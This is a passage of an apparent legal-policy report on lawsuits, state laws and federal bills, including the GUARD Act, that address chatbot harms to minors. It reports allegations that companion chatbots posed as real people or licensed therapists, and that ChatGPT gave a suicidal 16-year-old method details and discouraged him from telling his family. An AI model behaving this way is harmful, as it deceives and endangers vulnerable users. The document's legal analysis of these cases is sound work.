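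Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims in May 2025. Conway's most influential ruling was that the app could count as a product. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, so nobody can bring a product liability claim over the plot of a novel. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver, because the claim was about the app's design rather than its ideas. Conway likewise allowed Garcia to sue over design choices, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not over "ideas or expressions within the app".

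The distinction between design and expression may be hard to maintain at trial. The last messages to Sewell were expression, and a jury asked to consider only the design would still have read them. Conway's answer was that design defects made the harmful conversations possible. That reasoning works well for age checks, which would have kept a 14-year-old out whatever the chatbots wrote, but less well for a complaint that a chatbot was too affectionate, since a chatbot expresses affection through words. The GUARD Act avoids this issue because its offenses directly concern what a chatbot communicates, though this makes them easier to attack as restrictions on speech.

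The negligence claim survived even though nobody at Character.AI had custody of Sewell. Conway relied on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app. OpenAI disputes a similar claim in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

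Garcia also used a criminal statute in her civil case. Under negligence per se, a plaintiff can establish carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the victim. Garcia cited a Florida law that makes it a crime to intentionally simulate sexual activity live online for a viewer under 16. It applies if the defendant knew or had reason to know the viewer's age, a lower standard than the federal obscenity crime requires. Conway let the claim proceed, mainly because neither side had properly argued whether typed role-play counts as simulating sexual activity.

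The deceptive practices claim rested on chatbots that insisted they were real people or presented themselves as licensed therapists. Conway noted that Garcia alleged Sewell thought the characters were real, but not that he thought the therapist was licensed. Only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. It requires outrageous conduct, which in Florida usually involves physical contact, and Character.AI's conduct was not directed at Garcia herself.

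All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Conway accepted that they could assert their users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

The ruling also kept Google in the case. Character.AI's founders had developed an earlier chatbot at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety policies. Google later supplied computing power to Character.AI and paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a license to Character.AI's model. Conway held that Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google aided and abetted the wrongdoing, since Google could have learned from internal research that the product was defective. A Google spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

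In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that plaintiffs' lawyers might eventually "extinguish the AI industry." Neither has happened yet, and Garcia's case did not get far enough to support either prediction. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. The families presumably received money, but no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. Conway's order remains a useful precedent for other plaintiffs, although no other court has to follow it.

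### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four months after their son Adam died at 16. Their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, by their law firm, Edelson PC, brings claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition. Its contents are allegations except where OpenAI has confirmed them.

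The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. He told it about several suicide attempts. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he get help, but it also gave him detailed information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to help write a note to his parents.

OpenAI's moderation software allegedly assessed every message and image for risk. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone, although they routinely blocked users from getting copyrighted song lyrics.

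These figures are much better evidence for a negligence claim than for a criminal charge. A jury could easily decide that a reasonable company would have had someone review a 16-year-old's account after dozens of flags, let alone 377. But a flag that no employee reads does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about Adam. The last photograph he uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. That score supports the family's claim that the safeguards were defective, but in a criminal trial the defense could cite it to explain why nobody had been warned.

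The Raines' allegations about decisions by people at OpenAI would matter more to a prosecutor. They allege that in May 2024 the company stopped requiring ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm and instead instructed it to continue them without encouraging or enabling self-harm. In February 2025 the company allegedly removed self-harm from its list of "disallowed content". The Raines also allege that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

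The family also relies on OpenAI's published test results. According to the complaint, GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but scored 73.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI published the lower figure in August 2025, after Adam's death, so it does not prove what the company knew while he was alive, but it makes it harder for the company to claim ignorance after that date. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows and listing improvements it hoped to make.

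The Raines can win ordinary damages without proving that anyone consciously ignored a danger. They are also seeking punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and do require that proof. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a standard between those of an ordinary civil case and a criminal trial. Malice can include a willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, a senior person there must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. Punitive damages are therefore the closest civil equivalent of a GUARD Act prosecution, and the award could be far larger than $250,000.

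OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the complaint. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using the chatbot for self-harm. It also said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to press reports, OpenAI also invoked Section 230.

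The misuse argument looks weak, because it is easy to foresee that a teenager will ignore the terms of use. In California, misuse is a complete defense only if it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the harm. Otherwise, a jury can reduce the damages by the victim's share of the fault. The argument about Adam's history is stronger, because it bears on whether he would have died anyway.

Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raines' case with 11 other suits in a February 3 order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the coordination, and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to run them together. By March the state's Judicial Council had agreed to coordinate an initial ten, according to Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026). In October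 the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families still waiting in the autumn to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. As of early December 2026, no trial or final ruling in the Raines' case is publicly known.

Coordination saves the courts from deciding the same questions 33 times, but it probably delays the Raines, who sued first. It also combines cases with quite different victims. According to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), from the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the original request covered eight cases. Five were over deaths, and only two of those who died were minors. The other three were 23, 26 and 48, so the GUARD Act's offenses would not cover their conversations.

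Four of the five families of people who died, all except the Raines, also claim negligence per se, citing California's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. This claim may be harder to win than it looks, because after the Ozzy Osbourne case a family that relies on that crime has to prove intent, which an ordinary negligence claim does not require.

### Lawsuits and investigations by governments

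State attorneys general have mostly accused chatbot companies of misleading the public. All states have laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a state can usually enforce them without naming an injured person. The Florida Attorney General's office filed a suit on June 1, 2026, under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and its own power to bring common-law claims in the public interest.

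The Florida act allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, whereas most criminal statutes require much more to prove willfulness. Florida could therefore win penalties from a company that was only careless, and if a court counted each misled user as a violation, the total could quickly exceed the GUARD Act's maximum fine.

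On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but shared lawyers and long identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Many of the accusations resemble those that states made against Meta, which settled in August. OpenAI has responded that its protections for younger users lead the industry.

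Section 230 would be hard to use against a deception claim about OpenAI's marketing, because OpenAI wrote that marketing itself. This holds whatever the courts decide about ChatGPT's output. But a deception claim depends on what the company promised. A companion app advertised as unfiltered and risky would deceive fewer people than one advertised as safe for teenagers, although it might do more harm. States can still argue that such an app is unfair, but that usually requires weighing the injury against the benefits, which is harder than comparing an advertisement with the facts.

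The Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain for a study how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It has not publicly accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the law.

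Even if the FTC found a violation, it usually could not collect a civil penalty for a company's first unfair or deceptive practice. It would normally seek an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and the company can be fined more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. The order might protect children better than an initial fine, because it can require specific safeguards and last for 20 years.

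### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company reorganize or sell its business while a court holds off its creditors. Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company attributed the bankruptcy to its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In early December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval.

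A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses private lawsuits against the company. Families with unsettled claims are then usually paid alongside its other unsecured creditors, after any lender whose loan is secured by the company's property. If the company had $32 million left to cover $50 million of unsecured debts, each creditor would get 64 cents on the dollar before the costs of the bankruptcy. If families then established claims worth another $100 million, everyone's share would fall to about 21 cents, and a family with a $10 million judgment would receive about $2.1 million. Families might recover more from insurance or from a co-defendant with money, and the latter is one reason it mattered that Conway kept Google in Garcia's case.

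Bankruptcy does not stop a criminal case, and state regulators can generally continue their suits up to the point of collecting money. But a conviction would not bring in much money, because in a liquidation ordinary creditors are paid before fines that compensate nobody. That seems right, since a $250,000 fine paid ahead of the families would come partly out of what they would otherwise receive.

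The buyer will probably not inherit Character.AI's liabilities, because bankruptcy courts commonly approve sales "free and clear" of earlier claims, but it would be responsible for what it does with the chatbots after the sale. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, dozens of attorneys general filed a notice about the company's unresolved safety and privacy issues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They alleged that Character.AI had marketed the platform as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks."

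If the GUARD Act were in force, that notice would make it hard for a new owner to claim it had never heard of a problem. The notice alone would not be enough for a conviction, because it is about risks, and a prosecutor would still have to prove what the chatbots did with minors under the new owner.

### What a criminal statute would add

Criminal penalties would most clearly help in cases where no family is able to sue. Before any family has connected an injury to a chatbot, a whistleblower might reveal that it regularly urges minors to injure themselves. Or a family might be too distressed to spend years in court. A prosecutor could act on the company's records and one real conversation, without proving that the child was hurt. State attorneys general can already do something similar, but only if the company deceived people or a court accepts that the product was unfair.

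Federal prosecutors would also avoid Section 230 and arbitration clauses, which can defeat a family's lawsuit. A company could not end a prosecution by paying the family. Garcia's settlement left no public finding about what Character.AI had done, but a guilty verdict would provide one. Prosecutors often settle too, but a guilty plea at least requires the defendant to admit the crime or accept a conviction for it.

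It is less certain how much condemnation a GUARD Act conviction would carry. Because the offense would be only an infraction, a company might describe the penalty to customers as a regulatory fine. Headlines about a chatbot that solicited children to kill themselves would probably matter more than the offense's classification.

The families would receive little directly. The fine would not go to them, and restitution normally covers costs such as treatment, a funeral and lost income. Restitution does not pay for grief, which accounts for much of what a civil jury can award over a child's death. Prosecutors seeking restitution would also have to connect the harm to the offense, so they would have the same difficulty proving causation as the families.

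The bill could help families indirectly, because a conviction can prevent a defendant from denying the same facts in a later civil case. Courts sometimes make an exception for minor offenses, since a defendant may not have bothered to fight a small charge, but that reasoning is weak when the maximum fine is $250,000.

Families might also use the new crimes as a basis for negligence per se, as Garcia used Florida's law. They would have to prove the violation themselves, including the company's knowledge or reckless disregard, but only by the civil standard of more likely than not. Some state courts might reject these claims on the ground that Congress chose not to let private plaintiffs enforce the act, and the company could still raise Section 230 as a defense. For most families, an ordinary negligence claim would remain easier because they would only have to show that the company was careless.

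## State chatbot laws and the other bills in Congress

Most legislators who regulate chatbots have imposed duties on companies instead of creating crimes. A company might have to remind children that its chatbot is not human or refer a suicidal user to a crisis line, and a regulator or an injured user can sue if it doesn't. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) count eleven states that had passed such laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Hawaii's legislature had sent a similar bill to the governor, and Arizona's governor had vetoed one, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). About two months earlier, the same governor had signed Arizona's new law on encouraging a minor's suicide.

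### California's SB 243

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. A general assistant such as ChatGPT does far more than that, so it could well be a companion chatbot in California even if it is not an AI companion under the GUARD Act.

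The law's main safeguard against self-harm protects users of every age. Operators may not let a chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made. A company that had reported many referrals would struggle to claim later that it didn't know suicidal people were using its product.

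This duty would have covered the adults whom the GUARD Act's violence offense leaves out. But it requires a company to maintain a protocol, so if a chatbot urged a 15-year-old to self-harm despite a serious effort to prevent it, the company could argue that it had complied with SB 243. Under the GUARD Act, liability depends first on what the chatbot does, and a good protocol would help the company mainly as evidence that it was not reckless.

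When operators know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". SB 243 and the GUARD Act both use section 2256's definition of that conduct. But SB 243's restrictions mostly don't cover typed role-play, because a chatbot can write a 14-year-old an explicit scene without producing an image or telling the child to do anything.

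SB 243 does not define "knows". On an ordinary reading, the word requires actual knowledge, which gives a company some reason not to look for signs of a user's age. The self-harm protocol avoids this problem because it does not depend on age.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 minimum matters mainly for small injuries that nobody would otherwise sue over, especially if lawyers can combine thousands of claims. A family that had lost a child would have far larger actual losses. The law names no public enforcer, but California's unfair competition law generally lets the attorney general sue a business for breaking other laws.

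### New York, Washington and Oregon

New York's law on AI companions took effect two months before California's. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), the law requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer those users to crisis services and regularly tell users that they are talking to an AI. These duties apply to users of any age, so an operator cannot avoid them by not knowing how old its users are. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation. At that maximum, the penalties for 17 days would exceed the GUARD Act's maximum fine for one offense.

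Washington and Oregon passed stronger laws in March 2026. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Like California's law, they require suicide protocols and disclosures, but they also restrict how a chatbot behaves toward minors. Oregon requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest in minors or emotional dependence on them, and Washington requires operators to remind minors every hour that the chatbot is not human, as MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* describes. Washington also prohibits "manipulative engagement techniques" toward minors. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives the examples of building romantic bonds and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

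These limits cover conduct that the GUARD Act's sexual offense would not cover. In Oregon and Washington, an operator could be liable if its chatbot merely told a 13-year-old that it loved her. The GUARD Act would deal with such a chatbot through its separate ban on AI companions for minors.

The two states use different tests for a user's age. Washington's additional duties apply if the operator knows that the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors. Oregon's apply if the operator has reason to believe that the user is a minor, which should make it harder for operators to avoid the duties by ignoring evidence of a user's age.

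Injured users can sue in both Oregon and Washington. Oregon, like California, allows them at least $1,000 per violation. Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under its general consumer protection statute. A court can award actual damages and increase them up to threefold, with a cap of $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law*. But that statute covers losses of money or property, and Washington courts have not allowed personal injury claims under it. A family might recover a subscription fee under the new law, but would probably need a different claim for a child's death.

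Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out that many operators will have to comply with all three West Coast laws because the laws have similar scopes. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products are exempt. The GUARD Act's offenses leave less room for such exemptions because they cover every chatbot that is not a narrow tool.

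### The CHATBOT Act

On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee approved three bills that take the same general approach: the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the Kids Online Safety Act. It approved all three by voice vote, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote the CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. The bill relies mainly on parental control. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would allow a child under 13 to use a chatbot only through a family account, and would require a parent's consent before a teenager could open an account. A parent could use the family account to read every conversation, limit time spent and turn off notifications. The most protective settings would be the default.

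The committee added rules about what chatbots say. The approved version would require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from giving minors obscene material or "materially assisting suicide", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Companies would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and notify their parents if they have family accounts.

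"Assisting" may cover conduct that the GUARD Act's verbs leave out, such as explaining suicide methods to a boy who has asked about them. It may also leave out conduct that those verbs cover, such as urging a child to die without offering any practical help.

"Reasonable efforts" is a standard of care, so a company could violate it without noticing a risk. The company in the earlier example that never tested its assistant might not be liable under the GUARD Act, but it probably would be under the CHATBOT Act, because a reasonable company would at least test its assistant. The company that tested, found the fault and fixed it would have a good defense under both bills.

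As introduced, the CHATBOT Act covers only services that provide a chatbot as their "primary function". Character.AI and ChatGPT qualify, but a chatbot inside a social network, such as Snapchat's My AI, might not. That would be a large gap if the version the committee approved kept the same wording.

The CHATBOT Act and the GUARD Act also differ on parental consent. Under the CHATBOT Act, a parent could let a 16-year-old use a companion app, while the GUARD Act would ban the app for anyone under 18 even if a parent approved. If Congress passed both, the ban would prevail in practice, and parental consent would matter only for chatbots that are not AI companions.

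### The Youth AI Privacy Act

Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, aimed his bill (S. 4199) at the features that keep minors talking to chatbots. The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), the substitute text he offered in committee, would apply when a company knows a user is under 18. It would prohibit advertising to that user, rewards for time spent, push notifications, and the typing bubbles that make a chatbot look like a person composing a reply. Companies could not train models on the minor's data except to find and address risks of harm.

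The bill's most unusual rule would let a chatbot use a minor's personal information only within the current session, which would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever came first. A parent could extend the limit to a maximum of 30 days. During the markup, Cruz argued that parents should be able to choose a longer period because chatbot memory is useful for things like learning a language, according to Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026). Markey opposed removing the 30-day limit, and the committee kept it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026).

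A memory limit addresses a real weakness: the bill's findings state that safeguards degrade over long conversations, and OpenAI has acknowledged this about ChatGPT. Adam Raine's conversations went on for months, and a chatbot that reset every three days might never have become his closest confidant. But it would also have lost its record of his earlier suicide attempts. Read literally, the memory rule has no safety exception, so a chatbot could not use what a boy disclosed last week to recognize how much danger he is in today. The bill's other data limits allow companies to address identified risks, and the Senate should probably extend that exception to memory.

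The substitute would have let parents sue for actual and punitive damages. The committee removed that right, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group that had endorsed the bill, still welcomed the vote. The removal left Richard Durbin's AI LEAD Act as the main proposal for a federal right to sue over harm from AI, but that bill has not reached a floor vote.

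The substitute also prohibited retaliation against employees and others who report violations. The GUARD Act has no such protection, although prosecutors would often need an insider to prove what a company knew.

### The Kids Online Safety Act and the House package

The Kids Online Safety Act (S. 1748), or KOSA, is mainly about social media. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsors it with Blumenthal, the GUARD Act's coauthor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), the bill would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in designing features, to prevent and mitigate harms to minors, including suicidal behavior, eating disorders and sexual exploitation. This standard is close to ordinary negligence, but Congress lists the harms.

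KOSA would probably do little about standalone chatbots. The committee described it as covering social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming, and ChatGPT is not obviously any of these. A chatbot built into a social network or a game would be easier to cover. As introduced in 2025, the bill left enforcement of the duty of care to the FTC and let state attorneys general enforce most of the other duties.

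The House passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act (H.R. 7757), on June 29, 2026. It includes a weaker version of KOSA, without the duty of care, and a chatbot bill called the SAFE BOTS Act. As first introduced, the chatbot bill would require companies to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, give them information about crisis hotlines and advise them to take a break after three hours. These modest requirements resemble SB 243's. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the package.

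Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a comprehensive federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control. Senators Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, have another bipartisan chatbot bill. In August, the committee added two of Kim's amendments to the CHATBOT Act.

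None of the Senate bills is known to have had a floor vote by early December 2026, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on the House package. After the August markup, Cruz said he would seek passage on the floor and negotiate with the House. Blackburn told the committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version of KOSA. Like the GUARD Act, these bills will expire on January 3 unless Congress passes them first.

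### What it means to know a user's age

Suppose a 14-year-old girl uses a general-purpose assistant without giving her birth date. She complains to it about her eighth-grade teacher, but no employee reads the message. Under SB 243, the operator could plausibly argue that it did not know she was a minor.

The three Senate bills define knowledge more broadly, to include knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". To apply this definition, the chatbot bills direct regulators to consider whether a reasonable and prudent person in the company's position would have known. The girl's message is in the company's records, and anyone who read it would guess that she was about 13 or 14. A regulator would therefore have a good case, though the company could reply that no reasonable person reads millions of conversations.

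The House's chatbot provisions apply if the company "should have known". The Congressional Research Service, in *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), expects courts to ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. This test may be a little stricter, because a diligent company might analyze its conversations for signs of age and discover that the girl was a minor even if she had never mentioned school. In practice, courts may find the two tests hard to tell apart.

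The CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and both versions of KOSA state that they do not require companies to verify ages. But under either test, a company that is liable for what it should have noticed may decide that checking everyone is safer. The Congressional Research Service expects that some operators would do so under KOSA, while others might change their services for all users. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* treats age verification as a precondition for access under the CHATBOT Act. The bill's text does not require verification, but it is reasonable to predict that many companies would adopt it.

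Prosecutors under the GUARD Act might not have to prove what the company knew about this girl, but they would have to prove its mental state about the chatbot's conduct with minors. The duty bills mostly do not require that proof. A family account would help prosecutors with the part about minors, because the company would know from it exactly which conversations were with children.

### Whether duties work better than crimes

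The best argument for duties is that a company can know what to do before anyone is hurt. An engineer can build a three-hour reminder, a parental dashboard or a crisis referral and check that it works. The GUARD Act's crimes don't specify any such measures and have no safe harbor. Under the CHATBOT Act as introduced, a company would be treated as complying with the consent rules if it made the reasonable efforts required by existing children's privacy law to notify a parent and obtain consent.

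Duties can also involve parents, which criminal law cannot easily do. Notifying Sewell Setzer's or Adam Raine's parents might have helped. But if parents can read every conversation, a teenager who is gay, or whose father hits him, may stop confiding in a chatbot, and he may have nobody else to tell.

Businesses tend to prefer these duties to lawsuits, but many object to the duties as well. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on AI Markup* (2026) asks Congress for objective obligations enforced by public agencies instead of private suits. CCIA's *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026) objects to "prescriptive federal mandates" with vague standards and argues that parents already have tools they can use. CCIA represents large technology companies, including Google and Meta. Its objection to vagueness has some merit for KOSA's duty of care, but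 very little for a ban on push notifications.

Other critics think some of the bills require too little. Senator Marsha Blackburn called the House version of KOSA "toothless". In the *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), released by her office, she and Blumenthal argued that dropping the duty of care would "only maintain the status quo". They object to that omission, not to civil duties in general, which KOSA itself relies on.

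A more general objection is that companies can comply with narrow duties and still offer a dangerous product. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If so, crisis referrals like those California and New York require would not have been enough to save him. SAFE-Teen also supports this objection, because it found that many failures remained even when the chatbots had information showing that the user was a teenager. The objection applies less to duties to use reasonable care or make reasonable efforts, but these lack some of the clarity that makes duties attractive.

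Violations of the three Senate bills and the House package would count as violations of an FTC rule. Each violation can carry a civil penalty of more than $50,000, so five unlawful notifications to minors could cost a company more than the maximum criminal fine for one GUARD Act offense. To collect, the FTC would have to show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful or that the circumstances fairly implied it knew. That should not be difficult once Congress has banned a specific feature. State attorneys general could also seek damages for residents.

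Criminal penalties still have an advantage over civil ones because Section 230 has an exception for federal criminal law but no similar exception for civil enforcement by the FTC or the states. A company could try to use Section 230 against a civil rule about what a chatbot writes. It would have more trouble using it against rules on notifications, parental controls or memory, because those rules do not depend on who wrote the text.

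### Which state laws would survive

Under section 7(e) of the U.S. Senate's reported text, the GUARD Act would not affect the enforcement of any state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users. The act is therefore unlikely to preempt, or override, most of the current wave of state laws, although MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) suggests that it could.

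It is unclear how a court would decide whether a state law is protective enough. SB 243 is weaker in letting 16-year-olds use companion chatbots, which the GUARD Act would forbid, but stronger in protecting suicidal adults and letting injured users sue. The GUARD Act does not specify whether a court should compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

The answer may not matter much, because section 7(e) protects the stronger laws but does not expressly cancel the weaker ones. A weaker law would normally be preempted only if it conflicted with the federal act. A state law requiring a suicide protocol does not conflict, since an operator can keep children off its companion app and still maintain the protocol for adults. A state law that guaranteed teenagers access to companion apps would conflict, and would almost certainly be preempted.

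The other federal bills take a similar position. Markey's substitute uses nearly the same words as section 7(e). The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, and the House package would override only conflicting state laws and would let states give minors greater protection. The House package also preserves state contract, tort and product liability law, so families could still bring cases like the Raines'.

But Congress is also considering a much broader override. In September 2026, Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and the draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not published the text, so it was unclear whether the override would extend to child safety. The Chamber of Commerce wants a single national standard for online privacy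 and content protection, which would go well beyond catastrophic risks.

Section 7(e) could not protect SB 243 from such a law, because it limits only the GUARD Act's own effect on state law and Congress could still override SB 243 in another act. If Congress passed a broad override without an exception for children, California families could lose their right to sue under SB 243, even if the GUARD Act was already in force. They would not get a federal right to sue in its place, because neither the GUARD Act nor the committee's version of the Youth AI Privacy Act contains one.

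State chatbot laws have some political protection against that outcome. President Trump's executive order calling for a national AI framework asked Congress not to preempt state child-safety laws, and states led by both parties have since passed chatbot laws. Cruz has also written a chatbot bill that preserves stronger state protections, though he is negotiating another bill that would remove state AI laws. An express exception for child safety in the final text of that bill would reconcile the two and help state chatbot laws survive.

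### Duties, mental states and penalties compared

The table gives the main terms of each law and bill. The entries for KOSA's enforcement and the chatbot duties in the House legislation follow the versions first introduced. FTC penalties apply to each violation.

| Law or bill | Main duty | Mental state | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Maintain a self-harm protocol; for minors, give reminders and limit sexual material | None for the protocol; knowledge that the user is a minor for the rest | Injured users | The greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
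| New York | Detect suicidal users and refer them to help; disclose that the chatbot is an AI | None | State attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| Washington, from 2027 | Maintain a self-harm protocol; avoid manipulating minors | For the extra duties, knowledge that the user is a minor, unless the chatbot is aimed at minors | Injured users and the state attorney general | In private suits, actual damages, with an increase up to threefold capped at $25,000 |
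| Oregon, from 2027 | Maintain a self-harm protocol; avoid simulated romance with minors | For the extra duties, reason to believe that the user is a minor | Injured users | The greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| CHATBOT Act | Provide parental controls; make reasonable efforts against obscene material and help with suicide | Actual or fairly implied knowledge of age | FTC and state attorneys general | More than $50,000, plus damages in state suits |
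| Youth AI Privacy Act | Limit memory, advertising and features that encourage compulsive use | Actual or fairly implied knowledge of age | FTC and state attorneys general | More than $50,000, plus damages in state suits |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Use reasonable care in designing features | Actual or fairly implied knowledge of age for duties to known minors | FTC; state attorneys general for most other duties | More than $50,000 |
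| House package, chatbot provisions | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI; give crisis information | Knew or should have known the user's age | FTC and state attorneys general | More than $50,000, plus damages in state suits |
| GUARD Act, criminal offenses | Do not offer the public a chatbot that does certain sexual things with minors or solicits them to harm themselves or others | Knowledge or reckless disregard of what the chatbot does with minors | Federal prosecutors | $250,000 fine per offense |

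## Whether the offenses would survive a First Amendment challenge

If Congress passed the GUARD Act, companies would have 180 days to challenge it before the offenses took effect, and at least one probably would. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, told the Judiciary Committee in a letter a week before the vote that the bill was "destined to be struck down". But the letter is mostly about age checks and minors' access to AI, and a court could strike down those parts and leave the criminal offenses in place. The manager's amendment in the U.S. Senate includes a severability clause, which would keep the rest of the Act in force if a court found one part unconstitutional.

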